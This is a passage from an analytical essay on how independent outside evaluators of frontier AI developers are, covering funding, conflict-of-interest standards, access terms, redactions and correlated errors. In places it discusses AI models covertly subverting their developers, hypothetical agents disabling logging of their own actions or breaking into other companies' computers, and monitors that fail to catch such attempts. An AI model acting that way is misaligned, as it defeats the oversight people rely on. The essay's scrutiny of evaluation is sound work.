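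Philanthropy also has a version of the single-client problem. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few sources recur across the field. Donors' interests are also harder to identify than a developer's. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a lenient report, while one who gives because they fear catastrophe might be more impressed by an alarming one.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

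The best evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

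The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. These back-checks showed whether the auditor had reported accurately.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

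The researchers also had engineers measure pollution at plants under the old arrangement, and found that auditors there routinely filed false reports. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did.

The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from removing dishonest or incompetent auditors.

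The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme violations and honest reports therefore put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment.

#### Why the result belongs to the whole package

The plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Back-checks may have caused nearly all of the effect because auditors feared exposure. Random assignment alone might have been enough, because it stopped plants from rewarding a friendly auditor with next year's contract. The size of the fee may also have mattered, if auditors had previously been paid too little to measure properly.

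The accuracy bonus began a year later, but comparing the two years does not isolate its effect either, because auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. To separate the effects of all four parts, the experiment would have needed a group for each of the 16 possible combinations, with only about 30 plants in each.

Theory suggests that the parts depend on each other. Random assignment and central payment bring s, the client's share of the auditor's income in the earlier calculation, close to zero, which removes the reason to lie. But an auditor paid a fixed fee has little reason to measure carefully. Back-checks raise p, the chance of exposure, and the accuracy bonus rewards careful work.

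#### What carries over to AI

Back-checks could work for part of what an AI evaluator does. A developer could keep a copy of the tested version, and a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests on it. This would show whether the first evaluator had reported its results accurately, but not whether the tests covered the right dangers. Gujarat didn't have that second problem, because everyone agreed on which pollutants to measure.

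Random assignment would also have to change, because AI evaluators specialise, whereas an auditor who can measure soot at one plant can do it at another. A fund could still choose at random among the evaluators qualified to test for a particular danger, if there are at least two or three. The larger obstacle is that most frontier developers can still refuse an evaluator they don't like, while the law required the plants to accept an audit.

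Changing who pays evaluators would probably also help less in AI than it did in Gujarat. The auditors there were faking numbers on a large scale, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators. If AI evaluators' errors come mostly from short deadlines or immature methods, changing who pays them will do little to reduce those errors.

### Pooled funding for AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies in 2025, this would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what a large American listed company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify and offer them a protected way to report interference.

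This proposal goes further than central payment alone, because the developer would also lose its choice of evaluator. If a fund paid the bills but each developer still picked its own evaluator, a strict evaluator would lose work as it does now. Unlike the Gujarat arrangement, the proposal does not include random assignment or regular back-checks.

A shared fund protects evaluators less if developers can leave it. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million into a fund that divides the money equally among ten evaluators, and one developer withdraws over a harsh report. The evaluator that wrote the report loses $2 million of its $10 million, whereas it would have lost everything if that developer had been its only client. But the other nine evaluators also lose $2 million each, so they have a reason to urge the strict one to be gentler. If a law or a long contract made the contributions compulsory,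 no evaluator would lose money this way.

Even if contributions were compulsory, developers could jointly press for a lower rate if they decided that evaluations had become too slow or too alarmist. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money, and the fund's administrator to take input from industry. That may be the quickest way to start, but the fund would then need firm rules to keep contributors out of individual appointments.

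Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators away from a developer after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. An evaluator that knows it must leave next year has no future fees from that developer to protect. But each new evaluator must spend time learning how the developer's systems work, and rotation does nothing about evaluators' staff who hope for a job at the developer.

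Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. So far Anthropic pays Faculty directly. Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* consider a threat to independence. Anthropic's endorsement would be more convincing if the company also offered to give up that choice.

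According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the company, so they should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. METR can meet the funding condition but Faculty apparently cannot, so the condition either does not cover every evaluator or allows exceptions.

### The AEF-1 standard

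The evaluators that have to follow the AEF-1 standard wrote it themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded, published it in December 2025. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write it, and all three organisations were among its first adopters. However, Dave and colleagues note that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Commission, has endorsed key provisions.

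Four provisions of the standard, which runs to about 19 pages, bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the developer under evaluation.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
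- Item 3 of section 2.4 covers equity, and would include a stake that a competing developer holds in the evaluator.
- Item 5 of section 2.4 covers employment. The evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation also works, at the same time, for the developer or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 prohibits developers from controlling their evaluators and relies on disclosure for most other conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter, but it covers only embedded evaluators, and nobody can enforce its requests to developers. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment or other reward should depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that the evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report.

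Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator meets either set of conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects using criteria from AEF-1. The contracts were confidential, so its researchers had to judge independence from signs in public documents. They warn that something missing from those documents may still have existed. Checking is easier when an evaluator adopts AEF-1, but users still depend on the evaluator to fill in the form honestly and completely.

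### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in November that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and evaluators. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move freely among all three kinds of organisation. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety work.

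Bak-Coleman judges these ties by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if every detail of the conflict were published. He thinks they would, and compares the arrangement to a hypothetical one involving BP and Shell, a charity built on oil money, and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

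METR wrote the test for individual staff working on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman applies it to whole organisations and their donors. That seems reasonable, because users have no reason to care whether a bias comes from an individual, an organisation or a donor. But he maps connections without identifying any report that a donor or former employer slanted. The comparison with oil is also incomplete, since many AI safety donors support evaluators because they think the technology is dangerous, which could bias the evaluators towards alarm. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that he is partly concerned about whether the public will see the evaluators as legitimate, and the ties can damage public trust even if every report is accurate.

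People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. He reviewed it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published in December, and found what he calls glaring loopholes. He notes that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are to work on AI, although medicine has decades of experience with conflicts of interest.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

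Bak-Coleman's clearest criticism concerns the word "simultaneously" in the employment question. Someone who left the developer last month, or has just finished consulting for it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives two examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist omitted his old job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI, which credits him as a contributor to that model's system card.

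Bak-Coleman is right about the wording, although the general duty in section 2.4 of AEF-1 to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover a recent job. But people who fill in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it, and the METR example shows how a recent job can then go unmentioned. A 48-month rule like that of *PNAS* would have covered both researchers.

The employment question also does not cover job talks. One member of the team behind a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question is worded. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the question did not require it. Readers still had to judge how much the talks mattered, which would have been unnecessary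 under a rule that staff in job talks must step aside.

#### Relatives, rivals and donors

AEF-1 takes account of shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly, but its questions don't cover other relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then runs an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. The father has been asked to invest in the developer. The checklist's specific questions would reveal none of this, though the general duty to disclose might, if the evaluator took it seriously. Some evaluators disclose more than shares, as METR did with its staff's personal relationships. The standard could include a question about any large holdings that the evaluator knows a close relative has.

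Section 2.2 prohibits control only by the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking this rule. His real, less extreme example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, he cites two American heart associations whose rules let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

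The criticism about donors is harder to answer. Section 2.2 does not cover a donor who only owns shares in a developer, and Bak-Coleman objects that the standard lets such stakes go undisclosed. He expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal profit but not the whole conflict, because if the shares fall in price, the charity has less money to give away, possibly including grants to evaluators. An evaluator could deal with much of this by listing its largest donors, the percentage of its income each provides, and any large holdings in AI companies they are known to have.

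## Access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission for each evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

An evaluator's reputation can also depend on access. METR's reports on internal models carry weight largely because hardly anyone else outside the developers has seen those models. If the developers stopped giving METR access, its next report would be no better informed than any other capable outsider's. The dependence is partly mutual. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive named METR as a suitable evaluator when he called for outside scrutiny in September.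 It would therefore be awkward for the company if METR left and explained why, which gives METR a protection that a little-known evaluator lacks.

Fear of losing access can influence even an evaluator that cares only about safety. For example, an evaluator with a 90% chance of another invitation after each visit can expect nine more visits. If a blunt report would cut the chance of the next invitation to 60%, the expected number of further visits would fall to six. If the developer fixes one serious fault after every visit, the blunt report would have to do as much good as three fixes to make up for the lost visits. The evaluator might reasonably soften it, and users would then get a milder report than the evidence supports.

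METR and Redwood Research have described a similar pressure. They told readers of their report on the Hugging Face attack that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators in general, not only themselves, after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They had also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from these edits and OpenAI's redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. Because of this disclosure, readers know to ask whether the edits made the report fairer or just gentler, though they still can't tell which.

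### Four powers over an evaluation

A developer can influence what users learn through four separate powers:

- It can choose the evaluator, and sometimes approve each member of the team.
- It can set the scope, meaning the questions, models and period that the evaluator may examine.
- It can control which records the evaluator sees and which employees it may talk to.
- It can redact the report or block its publication.

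In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI agents sometimes switch off the logging of their own actions. The developer could hide this by hiring a biology specialist, who wouldn't look for it. It could hire a suitable evaluator but limit the work to models already on sale, which don't have the fault. It could withhold the records from the week when an engineer noticed the problem. Or it could let the evaluator find everything and then delete the page about the fault from the report, which is the only one of these methods that interferes with something the evaluator has written.

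A promise not to veto reports is worth little if the developer keeps tight control of scope and evidence. Evidence can also be missing without any bad intent. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have relied on less complete transcripts, even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

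Much of the argument in autumn 2026 was about publication. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential.

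### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

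Reuters reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (how the models are built). Otherwise, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. An information barrier separates the rest of METR's staff from the work.

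Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This right to criticise is a sensible check because METR, unlike its readers, knows what Anthropic removed. It works only if METR is willing to criticise a company when it wants to keep its access there.

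METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

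Anthropic justifies the approval rule by saying that new evaluators are still learning how its models work and building a working relationship with the company. New evaluators can misread results, but Anthropic could correct their mistakes by commenting on a draft, without a right to approve it. The rule also gives them two reasons to please Anthropic, which decides whether they can publish their current report and whether they move up a tier.

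Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than it fits Anthropic's control over the evaluator. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and has not given up the power to end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. OpenAI said that, depending on what each evaluation needs, they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

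METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR can sample records of the model's behaviour during training and tests, checkpoints, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

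Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is mostly supplementation, which may well make the models safer but gives users little independent check on OpenAI's claims.

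The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's, as the companies and evaluators described them in October and November 2026.

| Evaluator | Chosen by | Scope | Evidence and staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with three exceptions | No veto; redactions in predefined categories, which METR may criticise |
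| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods | Agreed data, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | One large training run, and probably the monitoring system | Agreed samples and records from the run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
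| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems, in little public detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Such approval can keep out people who might leak secrets, but also persistent critics.

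### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment has the most clearly defined design. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not lead models to subvert.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
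4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Agreeing on the claims in advance prevents a developer from quietly dropping a question once the answer looks bad. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, so users can see what its evidence does not cover. This list is much more useful than a statement that experts tested the model for alignment.

The claims also depend on each other. If OpenAI's monitors would miss most attempts at subversion, a search of the records that finds none is weak evidence that none occurred. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has tried it, a clean record lowers that figure to about 15% when the monitors catch 30% of such models, and to about 1% when they catch 95%. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability, so readers should be able to weigh the clean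 record and the quality of the monitoring together.

A claim-based assessment can still miss anything its claims don't cover. An agent that broke into another company's computers to finish a task, but hid nothing from OpenAI, might not contradict any of the four claims. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also covers only particular models and periods. Even for those, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, poses a security risk or is valuable intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

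Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something damaging. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Three refusals on the same subject would be informative, while one refusal in four months could simply mean that OpenAI's lawyers were cautious.

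### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

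Access to Slack and unplanned conversations matters because an evaluator doesn't know in advance what to ask for. A request for "all incidents in which the monitor failed" won't turn up an incident that OpenAI has filed under another name. An engineer might mention it over lunch, but she probably wouldn't if she had to notify the company first.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

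OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not show that the company has kept Altman's promise. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the pilot and the promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also noted that there were no standards for access or reporting, yet Anthropic gave METR something close to an employee's access within a month. In OpenAI's favour, it signed four evaluators at once, and METR may learn a good deal from the records of OpenAI's largest training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but insists that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

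OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's defence of the programme but not its reasons for the dismissals, so its account does not establish whether they were connected to the employees' concerns.

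An evaluator suffers when its main contact leaves, whatever the reason. A good contact knows which records exist and who understands them, and a replacement may need months to learn this. Other employees might also become more careful about what they tell outsiders if they suspect, rightly or wrongly, that helping evaluators is bad for their careers.

### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had set out its minimum conditions for embedded evaluation in the open letter of 18 September. They go well beyond the rules on ownership and payment:

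1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Developers should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the developer's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also have prompt, unfiltered contact with the developer's board, and face only a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
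4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the Forum's conditions, although the ban on architecture details goes beyond the exceptions the Forum would allow. OpenAI's arrangements don't meet the condition on access. SecureBio's lack of editorial control at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition, even though the work is narrower than full embedding.

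The letter's exception for intellectual property is a weak point. Reuters' sources said that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the developers regard as crucial intellectual property. A developer could therefore meet all five conditions and still remove the evidence readers most want to see.

### What a redaction does to a finding

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows how an evaluator can help readers account for missing information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and Anthropic gave it access to an unredacted version. METR reviewed both the version dated 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March, and explained the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

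Anthropic had not yet published the revised text, so METR said it would update its review again if the public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) did something similar in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research and development. These explanations told readers which text METR had reviewed. Without them, Anthropic could have changed its report after the review and still benefited from METR's approval of the earlier version.

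A more difficult case came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration overall.

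METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but not some of its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a comment on its own report, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

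Disclosing redactions helps readers judge how confident to be in an evaluator's conclusions. For example, a reader who starts out undecided about a claim might become 90% confident in it if METR published all its evidence and other experts found no mistake. If the evidence were hidden, METR's judgement alone might justify only 75% confidence. A reader who didn't know about the redactions would still be 90% confident, which is 15 percentage points too high.

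How much readers should discount a conclusion also depends on what kind of evidence is missing. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it. If the missing evidence were a simple count of failed tests, readers would only have to trust METR to copy the number correctly. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, but it described its view of AI's contribution as a best guess, so readers should discount that view more.

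Company interference is less of a concern for METR's finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, because Anthropic is unlikely to have used its redactions to create a criticism of itself. METR could still be wrong, and investors might regard fast progress as good news.

OpenAI's terms for an earlier pilot gave readers less information. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators disclosed this restriction, so readers knew that something might be missing but could not tell how important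 it was.

#### The case for confidentiality

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions to METR's November report, though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

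The roadmap argument is strong for methods but weaker for the size of their effect. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing a description might spread it to less careful companies within weeks. A more precise estimate of the acceleration would help governments judge how much time they have and reveal much less to rivals than the method would, though it might still encourage them to invest more in the same approach.

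Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A redaction can protect the public from a dangerous race and also protect a company's commercial advantage, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

McCandlish also described METR's assessment as separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the October terms allow redactions only in predefined categories. The November report therefore does not show how the October terms work in practice, though a broad category for trade secrets could lead to similar redactions.

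Developers could protect secrets and still give users more assurance than METR's word alone. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read all 100 pages and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. An evaluator could also publish its conclusion at once and the evidence on a later date fixed in the contract, because a trade secret often loses its value within a year or two.

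Reuters reported that developers have discussed preventing leaks by having employees watch embedded teams at work and by barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An employee in the room would discourage frank interviews. A ban on working for two developers would make evaluators more dependent on one developer and would stop METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI from the inside. Anthropic's approach of walling off a small team addresses the same fear with less harm.

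### Bargaining with several evaluators

Evaluators could in principle get better terms by refusing inadequate ones together, because developers have publicly promised outside scrutiny and need at least one credible evaluator. But a developer may need only one. If three evaluators refuse to work without full editorial control and a fourth accepts, the developer keeps its promise and the other three lose their access.

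A joint refusal by evaluators to accept poor terms becomes harder to sustain as their number grows. If each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of holding out for good terms, the chance that all of them do is 41% with four evaluators and 11% with ten. Specialisation makes refusal easier to sustain, because a developer that wants an expert test for biological weapons has few alternatives. American antitrust law may restrict competitors who agree to refuse a customer.

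The signatories of the Forum's letter made a joint request but did not promise to turn down anything less. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an arrangement with OpenAI that lets it speak only to researchers approved in advance. METR had published a proposal for alignment assessments in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assignment was "less expansive".

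Accepting such terms can still be the right decision. Transluce may find a serious gap in OpenAI's tests that nobody would have found if it had refused them, and terms can improve once a developer has seen that an evaluator keeps information confidential. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain how redactions affected its conclusions. These were different projects, so they are only weak evidence that terms are improving.

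OpenAI may also have learned that it can give each evaluator different terms. Mother Jones criticises it for this, although some differences make sense, since a study of model internals needs different data from a review of safety tests. Differences in publication rights are harder to justify this way. A developer could give later and larger assignments to the evaluator that had objected least, and outsiders would probably see only a growing partnership.

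Evaluators may find it easier to agree on disclosure than on minimum access. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that reports disclose access limits and redactions. An evaluator can adopt the disclosure rule without turning down a narrow assignment, and AEF-1 already includes part of it. Every report would state who chose the evaluator, what it asked to see and did not get, which employees it could meet, and what the developer removed. Users could then give less weight to a report produced under weak terms, and a developer would gain less by choosing an evaluator that accepted such terms.

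## What agreement and disagreement between evaluators show

If five evaluators with no ties to a developer reach the same conclusion about its system, users will trust that conclusion more than a single report. How much more they should trust it depends on whether all five could have made the same mistake. An evaluator is organisationally independent if nobody with a stake in the result can influence what it writes. Evaluators are statistically independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Five laboratories with separate owners, funders and staff are organisationally independent, but if they all run the same faulty test, they will all make the same mistake, which is called correlated error.

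### Counting independent assessments

Statisticians measure how closely two evaluators' errors move together with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If a user averages the estimates of n evaluators, the effective number of independent assessments is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula reflects how errors cancel. Averaging n estimates with unrelated errors divides the variance (the square of the typical error) by n. If the errors have correlation r, they cancel less, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one estimate. The effective number is one divided by that fraction.

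| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Very many | No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

When r is 0.6, going from five evaluators to ten barely raises the effective number. Adding a sixth evaluator of a different kind, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first five, would be much more useful, raising the effective number from 1.5 to 2.

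The formula assumes that all the evaluators are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the user averages their estimates. These assumptions are rarely exactly true. Nobody can calculate r directly for most safety findings, because that requires knowing the right answers. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ways of adding evaluators than for calculating a figure for any real group.

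Correlated errors also make the evaluators look more reliable than they are. In the earlier example of safety scores, each honest evaluator had a typical error of 10 points. If r is 0.6, the scores of five such evaluators will scatter around their average by only about 6 points. A user who thought the errors were unrelated would conclude that the average had a typical error of about 3 points, when it would be about 8.

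Many safety findings are passes or fails, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them, but shared mistakes weaken the evidence from agreement in a similar way. In the example of the five honest evaluators, half of all systems were unsafe, and each evaluator passed 20% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. Suppose 12% of unsafe systems have a fault that none of the five can detect, so all five pass them. On the other systems their mistakes are independent, and each evaluator still passes 20% of unsafe systems overall. The chance that a system is unsafe is still 18% after one pass, but it only falls to 17% after all five evaluators pass it. If all the mistakes were independent, it would fall to about 0.05%.

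### Where correlated error comes from

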